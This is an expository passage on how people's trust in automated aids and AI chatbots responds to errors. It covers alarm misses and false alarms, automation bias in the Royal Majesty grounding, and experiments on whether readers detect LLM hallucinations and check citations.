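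False alarms are the more noticeable error when a glance shows that nothing is wrong, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. In a murky sonar image, however, a false alarm puts a rectangle around something that looks a bit like a mine. A miss may be easier to notice there, because the student has found a mine without help.

### Errors on easy tasks

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants search for targets with an imperfect aid and varied how easy its errors were to recognise. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones.

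People who saw the aid fail on easy trials distrusted and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials too, where they most needed help. They also became more willing to report targets and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* for the view that failures on easy tasks harm trust more because people notice them more.

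Noticing the error is only part of the mechanism. The user also concludes that an aid that cannot detect such an obvious target is probably no good at the hard ones either. Bayes' theorem shows how strong this inference can be. Suppose a user thinks an aid is either good or poor, with these invented error rates.

| | Errors on easy cases | Errors on difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 1% | 20% |
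| Poor aid | 20% | 40% |

The user starts out 90 percent sure that the aid is good, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each noticed error changes the odds according to

new odds = old odds × P(error if good) / P(error if poor)

After an error on a difficult case, the odds are 9 × 20/40, or 4.5 to 1, and the user is still 82 percent sure. After an error on an easy case, the odds are 9 × 1/20, or 0.45 to 1, and the user is only 31 percent sure. At the start, the user expects the aid to make errors on 22 percent of difficult cases. The difficult error raises that figure to 24 percent. The easy error raises it to 34 percent, even though the aid has not yet handled a difficult case.

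This reasoning is sound if the same cases are difficult for the aid and the user. It usually works for human colleagues. But a machine may fail on an image that anyone could read and still do well on images that defeat most people. The user then rejects good advice because of a largely unrelated error. Madhavan and colleagues therefore recommend telling operators about an aid's specific limitations, so that they can better distinguish its accuracy from their own.

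*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives some support for this. In each of 40 trials, participants tried to recognise an image they had seen before, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, and then rated their trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust somewhat more when the participant's first answer had been right, though this effect was only marginally significant. It also lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong. So participants responded to the consequences of an error as well as to how easily they could see it.

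*Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that people who find a task hard may depend more on an aid, even when they would do better alone. Whether the aid's additional errors are visible therefore partly determines whether a harder task raises or lowers dependence.

For an aid's errors to have their full effect, people also need to know which aid made them. In the shape-sorting experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an aid's reliability affected performance less when aids of different reliability alternated at random than when participants worked with one aid at a time.

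### Warnings on the road

Driving is a harder test in one respect, because a warning is useful only if the driver acts at once. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers short dashcam clips and measured how quickly they responded to hazards.

In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers reported whether it was on the left or the right. A warning of three beeps accompanied 80 percent of the hazards and missed the rest. It started between half a second before the hazard appeared and a tenth of a second after. Drivers still used the warning despite the misses, and it made them faster at every timing. They responded on average 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared when the beeps started half a second before it, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard came together.

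For the second experiment, Song and Wolfe recruited 48 other drivers and added clips without hazards, so that the beeps could be false alarms. The warnings were right in 80 percent of the clips for one group and in 50 percent for the other. When there was a hazard, the beeps did not measurably change speed or accuracy in either group.

For one group, ignoring the warning was the right response, because half the clips contained a hazard and a warning that is right half the time then has a d′ of zero. The other group's warning was informative, with a d′ of about 1.7 and a PPV of 80 percent, but these drivers were alert and located hazards with about 93 percent accuracy, so the beeps could help them little. Song and Wolfe add that tired or distracted drivers might make more use of such a warning.

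The experiments show that drivers can use a warning that misses hazards and disregard one that is just as reliable overall but also gives false alarms. The false alarms may not explain the whole change between the experiments, because the share of clips with a hazard also fell from all to half, and drivers now had to decide whether there was a hazard before saying where it was. The researchers did not measure trust.

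Other driving experiments have found that drivers tolerate false alarms better. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers experienced at most eight false alarms in a session and kept complying with the warnings, whereas drivers in their own study experienced at least 20. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms before they stop complying, though nobody has established the number.

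They also describe research on "unnecessary" alarms, which sound for an understandable reason although no danger follows, such as a warning about a pedestrian who steps towards the kerb and then stops. These count as false alarms in signal detection theory, but drivers comply more with systems that give them than with systems whose false alarms seem to have no cause, and also rate the first kind more favourably. The Dalhousie researchers' database explanation may have had the same effect on their students.

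### Distrust that spreads

An error can also affect trust in a machine that did not make it. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had participants monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it worked perfectly. Researchers call this system-wide trust, in which people judge a set of machines as a whole. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) calls the spread "contagion" in its title.

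The co-commander experiment had the opposite result, as the miss-prone aid apparently made the human adviser look better. Perhaps distrust spreads between advisers that people see as the same kind of thing, but not between a machine and a person. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. If distrust does spread this way, a user who catches one chatbot inventing a source might well become warier of other chatbots but think more highly of a librarian.

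### Error type and overall reliability

No meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, seems to have tested whether error type affects trust when overall reliability is held equal. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance*, studied how well people and alerts perform together. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, cites their work for a link between 67 percent reliability and better performance. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier synthesis by Wickens and Dixon for a threshold of 70 to 75 percent, which is similar to the 30 percent error limit that Drnec and colleagues report. These thresholds combine misses and false alarms into a single percentage, and they concern performance rather than trust.

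The two influences are also hard to separate outside a laboratory. Knocton and colleagues could keep reliability at 83 percent because half of their images contained a mine. If only one image in ten had contained one, and the aid had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the setting with fewer false alarms would have been right 87 percent of the time, with a PPV of 42 percent. The other would have been right 77 percent of the time, with a PPV of 29 percent. Where signals are rare, an aid that gives more false alarms will usually make more errors in total, and a loss of trust might reflect only that larger total.

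### When false alarms cost more trust than misses

Some researchers have found the asymmetry in trust ratings themselves. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) reports that Chancey and colleagues found in 2017 that false alarms affected trust more than misses did. A later team that included Chancey tried to remove the most obvious explanation, a difference in how noticeable the two errors are. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), they gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid for drones whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable, and trust fell by similar amounts with both.

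Although participants distrusted the two aids equally, they complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, much as Meyer had predicted.

False alarms are therefore most likely to reduce trust more than misses do when people notice the false alarms but overlook the misses. This will be common with ordinary alarms, especially if a false alarm seems to have no reasonable cause. The difference should shrink or disappear when both errors are obvious, as on Madhavan's easy trials, or when people can't confidently recognise either, as in the sonar images. However, the Illinois results suggest that noticeability is probably not the only factor.

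Misses might reduce trust more than false alarms when they are dangerous. Zhao and colleagues hypothesized this for a planned experiment on semi-autonomous cars, because a miss can cause a crash while a false alarm is a nuisance. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that trust fell more after bad outcomes, which supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

The effect of a hallucination may depend more on the reader's knowledge than on how closely the hallucination resembles a false alarm. A doctor who sees a chatbot invent a symptom of measles has caught an easy error, and may reasonably doubt what the chatbot says about rarer diseases. A patient who reads the same sentence is more like the student looking at a rectangle on a sonar image. Both see something plausible and cannot tell that it is wrong.

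## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: a plausible error that stayed hidden

Unnoticed, plausible errors caused trouble on ships and aircraft long before language models existed. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and about 17 miles west of where its officers thought it was. For about 33 hours the navigation system had displayed a position that looked normal but was increasingly wrong. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

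### A loose cable and a normal display

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, traced the error to the GPS antenna cable. According to its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the navigator tested the GPS receiver before the ship left port at noon on 9 June and found nothing wrong. At 12:52 the cable began to separate at its connector, interrupting the signal. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12.

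The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point and the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not include the effects of wind or current. An east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship west-south-west, so the error grew by about half a mile an hour on average.

The receiver's screen showed estimated coordinates in the same format and digit size as satellite ones. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was made by another manufacturer, whose designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions and steered to keep them on the planned route. An electronic map on the radar screen showed the ship following that route almost exactly.

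There was an alarm for bad positions, and it is worth seeing why it stayed silent. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and compared it with the receiver's position. The alarm sounded if

|receiver's position − autopilot's estimate| > 200 metres

With a satellite signal, comparing the two positions could reveal an error. Without one, both positions were estimates from the same compass and speed log. If the wind carried the ship off course, both were wrong by the same distance, and the difference between them stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted. At the average rate of drift, a comparison with the ship's true position would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes.

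### Cues on the bridge

Other cues were available throughout the voyage or for much of it.

| Cue | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Chirps from the receiver when it lost the satellites | They lasted one second in all, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console |
| The letters "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite position) on the receiver's screen | They were very small, and the officers had often seen them during brief, harmless faults |
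| A connection for a loud external alarm | The installer had not connected one |
| Hourly positions plotted by hand on a paper chart | The officers took the positions from the GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that showed the true position at the grounding site | The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| A depth alarm, normally set to 3 metres of water under the keel | It was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres |
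| An automatic log of course and speed | It recorded courses of 197° and 0° while the ship steered about 336°, but it stood against the rear wall of the bridge |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two navigation systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the drift, which at the average rate would have reached about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

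Earlier GPS faults may have made this one harder to notice. During those faults, which the crew called "chopping", the signal would degrade for a few minutes at a time, the map would jump about and the position alarm would usually sound. The crew had learned to recognise a GPS fault by the jumping map and the alarm. On this voyage there was neither, and the earlier faults had given them no practice in noticing a fault without those signs. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to depend on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of reading the receiver's own status display.

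The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* describes a passenger ferry whose electronic chart, like the Royal Majesty's navigation system, continued by dead reckoning after a GPS fault. On the ferry, several alarms were sounding as the officers changed watch.

### The last evening

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a target on the radar and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target appeared when and where he expected that buoy, but it was probably a different buoy 15 miles to the west-south-west, which is close to the distance and direction the ship had drifted. He could not check by eye because of the glare of the setting sun. When the captain asked about the buoy, the chief officer told him they had passed it, and the captain did not ask whether anyone had actually seen it. By coincidence, the radar, which was independent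 of the GPS, had appeared to confirm the false position.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and shortened the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the shipping lanes. Shortly after 22:10 the lookouts reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action.

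A fishing boat had also tried to warn the Royal Majesty by radio at 20:42. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, partly because the correct position given in the call was about 17 miles from where he mistakenly believed his ship to be.

The ship veered sharply, and the captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and found Nantucket less than 10 miles away. Minutes later, at 22:25, the ship grounded.

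The NTSB concluded that the officers had in effect been "sailing the map display", which hid the error from anyone who looked at nothing else. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that the investigators concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". That criticism is fair to the official statement of probable cause, which has little about ordinary seamanship, but less fair to the NTSB's analysis, where the NTSB says that good watchkeeping by the two officers could have prevented the grounding.

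### Automation bias

To explain the officers' behaviour, the NTSB cited work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka on "automation bias", a tendency to follow an automated aid at the expense of other information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two errors that can result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary information. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid has not reported it. "Omission" here means a lapse by the user, not something missing from a model's answer. In alarm terms, errors of commission reflect too much compliance, and errors of omission too much reliance.

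The officers made both kinds of error. They did not question the position on the display while the alarm was silent, and the chief officer identified a buoy largely because the display showed his ship near it.

An accident cannot show whether people would have missed the same problems without the aid. Skitka's first experiment tested this with 80 students, who kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The students faced 100 events in just over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

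Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, they responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the unaided students. The aid improved overall performance but led people into errors they would hardly ever have made without it.

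High trust does not obviously explain the errors. On average, students estimated that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Opinions of the aid did matter somewhat, since students who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong made fewer errors of both kinds. But errors were at least as closely associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, which correlated 0.44 with errors of omission and 0.66 with errors of commission. These correlations come from a questionnaire given afterwards, so students may partly have been explaining their own mistakes.

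The Royal Majesty had several people on watch and a captain who checked on them. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that working in pairs did not measurably reduce how often students followed the aid's wrong instructions or missed events it did not announce. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, also made no measurable difference. Students who were taught about both errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

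Medical AI can have a similarly mixed effect. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

### Complacency

The NTSB also cited research on complacency, in which people stop supervising a system closely enough to notice its failures. The best-known experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), tested 40 people on a flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail an experiment of the same design with 24 people.

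Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges. Each 10-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones the automation missed. For half of the participants, the automation was equally reliable in every block, detecting either 14 of the 16 malfunctions or 9 of the 16. For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels.

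In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's failures they caught. From the second block on, the group with varying reliability caught more, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80 percent. The constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The 1993 paper also reports substantially worse detection with constant reliability after about 20 minutes. The two groups did equally well on tracking and fuel management, so the varying-reliability group did not catch more failures simply by neglecting its other tasks.

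More surprisingly, whether the automation caught 14 malfunctions or only 9 made no significant difference within the constant group. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as it behaves the same way.

Unnoticed errors may also help explain why people did not supervise the poorer system more closely. If neither the automation nor the participant caught a malfunction, the gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds. Someone who caught 2 of the poorer system's 7 failures would therefore have seen as many failures as someone who caught both of the better system's failures. This would not explain why varying the poorer system's reliability helped.

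The ship's case only partly parallels this research. Its GPS had worked well for more than three years, apart from the chopping, which fits the finding about constant reliability. But in the 1993 research, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, accordingly links complacency to several tasks competing for attention. It adds that experts are susceptible too and that simple practice does not overcome it. The second officer was on autopilot in calm seas and good visibility, so overload is an unlikely explanation. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, which is closer to boredom.

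### How far the comparison with hallucinations holds

The false position and a hallucinated reference both have the same format as a correct answer, and a check on either can fail if it relies on the source of the error. Plotting the GPS coordinates on a paper chart looked like verification but could only reproduce the receiver's mistake. Asking a chatbot whether a paper it has just cited is real can fail in the same way, unless the chatbot looks the paper up.

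The receiver properly calculated the position from the ship's heading and speed, so it was not quite a fabrication in the sense that a hallucination is. It misled people because they took it for a satellite position. The receiver displayed its change of method, though in letters too small to attract attention, whereas a language model often gives no such sign.

The officers also had other instruments within a few steps and could look out of the window, whereas a chatbot's user often has no independent source at hand. A ship that stays off course near a coast will probably hit something, but a false sentence can remain in a document indefinitely, or until someone else finds it, as happened with court filings and a consultancy report.

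The pattern of the errors may matter most. The Royal Majesty had one fault with one cause. After the first few hours, any careful comparison with an independent source would have exposed it, and would have shown that every later position was suspect too. A model's errors are scattered among correct statements. Suppose that 2 of the 20 references in an answer are invented and a reader checks 5 at random. The probability that both invented ones are among the 15 left unchecked is

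(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 0.55

So more often than not, the reader finds five genuine references and has some reason to trust the rest. If the check turns up an invented one, the reader still doesn't know which other reference is invented and has to check the remaining ones one by one, whereas the ship's officers could discard every GPS position since the cable failed.

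## How often readers notice hallucinations: three online experiments

Some readers check at least a few of an answer's references, while others only judge whether the answer sounds right. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how well that judgment works by showing 419 people in the United States a mixture of true and false answers written by a chatbot.

### Slightly false and grossly false answers

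The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and left out polarising and obscure topics. For each question, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote one genuine answer, which the researchers checked by hand, and two false ones. To get the false answers, the researchers told the model it was playing a game that it could win by producing hallucinations. They asked for subtle changes in one version (a "minor" hallucination) and substantial changes in the other (a "major" one).

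| Question | Genuine | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the sun when seen from space? | White | Pale violet | Neon green |
| How did Napoleon's height compare with the average? | 5 ft 6.5 in, slightly below | 5 ft 4 in, notably shorter | 7 ft 2 in, a giant |

Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of the participants also saw, with every answer, a general warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The paper gives the shares of correct and unsure judgements, and the remaining shares below are calculated from them.

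| | Genuine | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Judged inaccurate, no warning | 9% | 25% | 48% |
| Judged inaccurate, warning | 8% | 32% | 57% |
| Judged accurate, no warning | 72% | 50% | 27% |
| Judged accurate, warning | 72% | 46% | 23% |

On average, readers rated the three kinds of answer in the right order of accuracy, but they often did not recognise the errors. Without the warning, they accepted half of the minor hallucinations and more than a quarter of the major ones. They judged only a quarter of the minor ones inaccurate.

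The detection rate of 25 percent is close to the 30 percent assumed earlier for an assistant that fabricates in 10 percent of its answers. At the measured rates, a reader of that assistant would notice a fabrication in 2.5 percent of all answers and wrongly suspect one in another 8 percent. The apparent error rate of 10.5 percent would be close to the true rate, but only by coincidence, since roughly three out of four suspicions would be wrong.

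Everyday readers probably notice hallucinations less often than these participants did. Nahar and colleagues asked them to judge every answer, and according to the ethics statement, everyone knew the texts could include hallucinations. Two thirds of the answers were false, some absurdly so, which would make most people wary after a while. But the participants had no personal stake in the answers, and someone who needs to know a drug dose may read more carefully.

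### What a general warning can do

The warning led readers to doubt more of the hallucinated answers but not more of the genuine ones, even though it did not indicate which answers were false. With each reader treated as a detector and "inaccurate" as the alarm, the warning raised sensitivity (d′) from about 0.70 to 0.93 for minor hallucinations and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major ones. It apparently reminded readers to look more carefully.

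The improvement was small, though. Unaided students reading the Illinois gauge had a d′ of 3.03, and even with the warning, readers accepted nearly half of the minor hallucinations. The warning also had no measurable effect on how often people "liked" or shared false answers. It's also unclear how long such an effect would last. The experiment took most people about a quarter of an hour, whereas a regular user sees the same notice under a chatbot's answers every day and may stop reading it. (Warnings attached to single claims are a different matter, because they work much more like alarms.)

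### Does searching help?

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave some readers a way to check the answers. Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers, three of each kind, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question, which the researchers had saved in advance. The third group got a search bar with the query already typed in, and had to run the search and upload a screenshot of the results.

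All figures below are averages on scales from 1 to 5. The last row combines ratings of the model's competence, reliability, likability and helpfulness with people's willingness to use it again.

| | No search | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy: genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Perceived accuracy: minor | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Perceived accuracy: major | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
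| Confidence: genuine | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence: minor | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence: major | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| Rating of the model | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers by similar amounts, but only people's own searches raised the ratings of genuine answers. The quality of the results cannot explain this difference, because about 91 percent of the results in both groups contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system offers evidence for its own answer, but accept evidence that the answer is wrong.

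The ratings of minor hallucinations are less encouraging, because they stayed above the midpoint of the scale even though readers usually had the correct answer in front of them. But an average of 3.4 does not show how many people recognised the error. The average would be 3.4 if 20 percent of readers recognised it and rated the answer 1 while the rest rated it 4, but also if nobody recognised it and 60 percent rated the answer 3 while the rest rated it 4.

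Confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. People who enjoy thinking hard were more confident about all three kinds of answer, but they were better than others only at judging major hallucinations. Doing their own searches made people clearly more confident about genuine answers. For minor hallucinations, no difference in confidence between any two groups was statistically significant.

Readers who had search results rated the model about 0.2 points lower. They may have noticed more of its errors or disliked the extra work, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A later experiment with 800 people examines noticing directly. The 3.55 rating from readers without search results seems more remarkable, because it is above the middle of the scale even though the system had just given them false answers two times out of three.

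These readers also rated the false answers higher than the unwarned readers did in the 2024 experiment (3.66 vs. 3.29 for minor hallucinations and 3.01 vs. 2.56 for major ones). Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods, but the participants and the instructions to the models also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Citations that nobody opens

Many chatbots now attach sources to their answers, which should make checking easier. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group received answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were small numbers in brackets that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over them.

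Some participants got relevant citations, which were the top results of a Google search for the text of the answer. Others got random citations, taken from those for other people's questions. The random pages were real but had nothing to do with the answer.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did.

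Ding and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their claim that citations increased trust even when they were random. In their regression, which adjusts for age, education and similar factors, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations, and the standard error of each estimate was about 0.09. The evidence is stronger that people trusted answers with random citations nearly as much as answers with relevant ones.

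Participants could hardly have noticed a problem with the citations without looking at them, and they moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10 percent. Counting this as checking is generous, because it means seeing a web address and not reading the page. Of the participants with five citations, 58 percent checked at least once, compared with 25 percent of those with one, perhaps partly because the mouse is more likely to cross a row of citation numbers by accident.

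People trusted the answers they checked less than the answers they didn't check. The data show only that checking and lower trust went together, not which caused the other. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which could suggest that checking lowered trust. The researchers' theory is that the cause runs the other way. They treat trust as "anti-monitoring", meaning that people monitor more closely what they already distrust.

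Ding and colleagues found no evidence that people rated the chatbot's next answers lower after checking a random citation. They had expected that seeing an irrelevant source would damage trust. There were few such cases, and people may not have been able to tell from a web address alone that the source was irrelevant. The researchers also did not vary whether the answers were true, so the experiment concerns whether people notice bad support for an answer, not whether they notice a false answer.

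In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine commercial chatbots and judged how accurate the answers were. They hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time with every chatbot. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the low rates are still notable because the students' task was to judge accuracy.

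### Why small fabrications pass

A minor hallucination leaves most of the answer intact. The false answer about Napoleon has the right man, the right period and a believable height, and only the number and the emphasis are wrong. When participants in the 2024 experiment were asked how they had identified false answers, 71 percent mentioned unverifiable claims, 58 percent logical errors and 58 percent a lack of common sense. Logic and common sense would be enough to reject a claim that Napoleon was 7 feet 2 inches tall, but a reader has to know his true height to reject 5 feet 4 inches, because nothing about that figure is illogical.

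Many readers lack that knowledge even when the error is large. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users one answer each about gardening, physics or medicine. The false answers advised watering a snake plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the usual dose. Participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the right ones 3.78. This gap is much smaller than in either Nahar experiment, possibly because each person saw only one answer and had no absurd ones to compare it with.

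Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. A person who is unsure of a fact often hesitates or muddles the details, but a language model can write about an invented fact as smoothly as a real one. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also tended to confuse correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency. The study is largely interpretive, so it helps to explain how errors go unnoticed but does not measure how often this happens.

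Then there is the cost of checking. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. That can be a perfectly sensible decision. Let q be the probability that an answer is wrong, s the probability that a check would reveal the error, L the cost of acting on the error and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

q · s · L > C

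Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and reveals 80 percent of errors, and an error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average if the error rate q is above 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4 percent. A user who notices an error rate of only 3 percent will not check, although the true rate of 10 percent would make checking worthwhile. Errors can therefore continue to go unnoticed because missing them makes the assistant look too reliable to be worth checking.

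### Checking when nobody asks for it

Most people say they check a chatbot's answers at least sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, Warren and colleagues found 39 who never verified the answers and 14 who always did. The other 95 percent were somewhere in between, a category that includes both rare and near-constant checking. Respondents most often checked by searching online or reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. But people don't always remember such habits accurately, and they may prefer to describe themselves as careful.

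Records of real conversations avoid that problem but miss most of what users do outside the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, they questioned or disputed it 28.7 percent of the time. This is not the rate at which users detected errors, because some were challenging correct answers and others were only asking the chatbot whether it was sure.

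The figure could understate how often people check answers, since the records do not include clicks on sources or searches in another tab. It could also overstate it, because it leaves out everyone who read the answer and closed the window. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer who checked samples of those labelled as questioning or disputing an answer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

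Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9 percent of the answers that users replied to in this way appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a written-out web address. Other kinds of link were available in some cases, but many users who wanted to check would have had to find the source themselves.

People may check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares conversations in which its model Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a piece of code, with conversations in which it did not. The sample was 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When there was an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, which is an omission rather than a fabrication. Users may have checked the finished work outside the conversation,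 such as by running the code.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closest to recording what people do outside the chat. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were right and three wrong. Participants could consult anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants probably visited websites more often than they would in daily life, because they earned a bonus for correct answers, knew about the tracking and had a search button on every page.

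The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people consulted other sources. People who trusted chatbots more consulted other sources less, and people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot visited ordinary websites more. Those visits did not predict more correct answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results often mislead, so a participant could open several pages and find the chatbot's mistake repeated.

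## Noticed and unnoticed hallucinations in one experiment of 800 people

Readers miss many hallucinations, but that alone doesn't show how hallucinations affect their trust. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people whether they noticed an error and how much they trust the system, and few do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI output that could be wrong. Nearly all measured whether people acted on the output, but the paper classed only two as examining whether people doubted it.

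Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people about noticed and unnoticed hallucinations. They posted the paper in November 2025 and have since revised it.

### One explanation per person

The participants judged an AI system's moral reasoning. Each saw an image of an everyday situation, a short description, a step-by-step explanation and a verdict, either "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong". The 400 situations came from MORALISE, a test collection that labels each situation with the majority's moral judgement. The verdict matched the label for half of the participants and contradicted it for the other half.

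GPT-4 wrote clean explanations for both verdicts, without invented details or gaps in the logic. To create the flawed versions, the researchers used a procedure that picked out a sentence important to the verdict and made one small change:

- For an omission, it deleted the sentence and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, it reversed the sentence's claim, so that the explanation conflicted with itself.
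- For a hallucination, it added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

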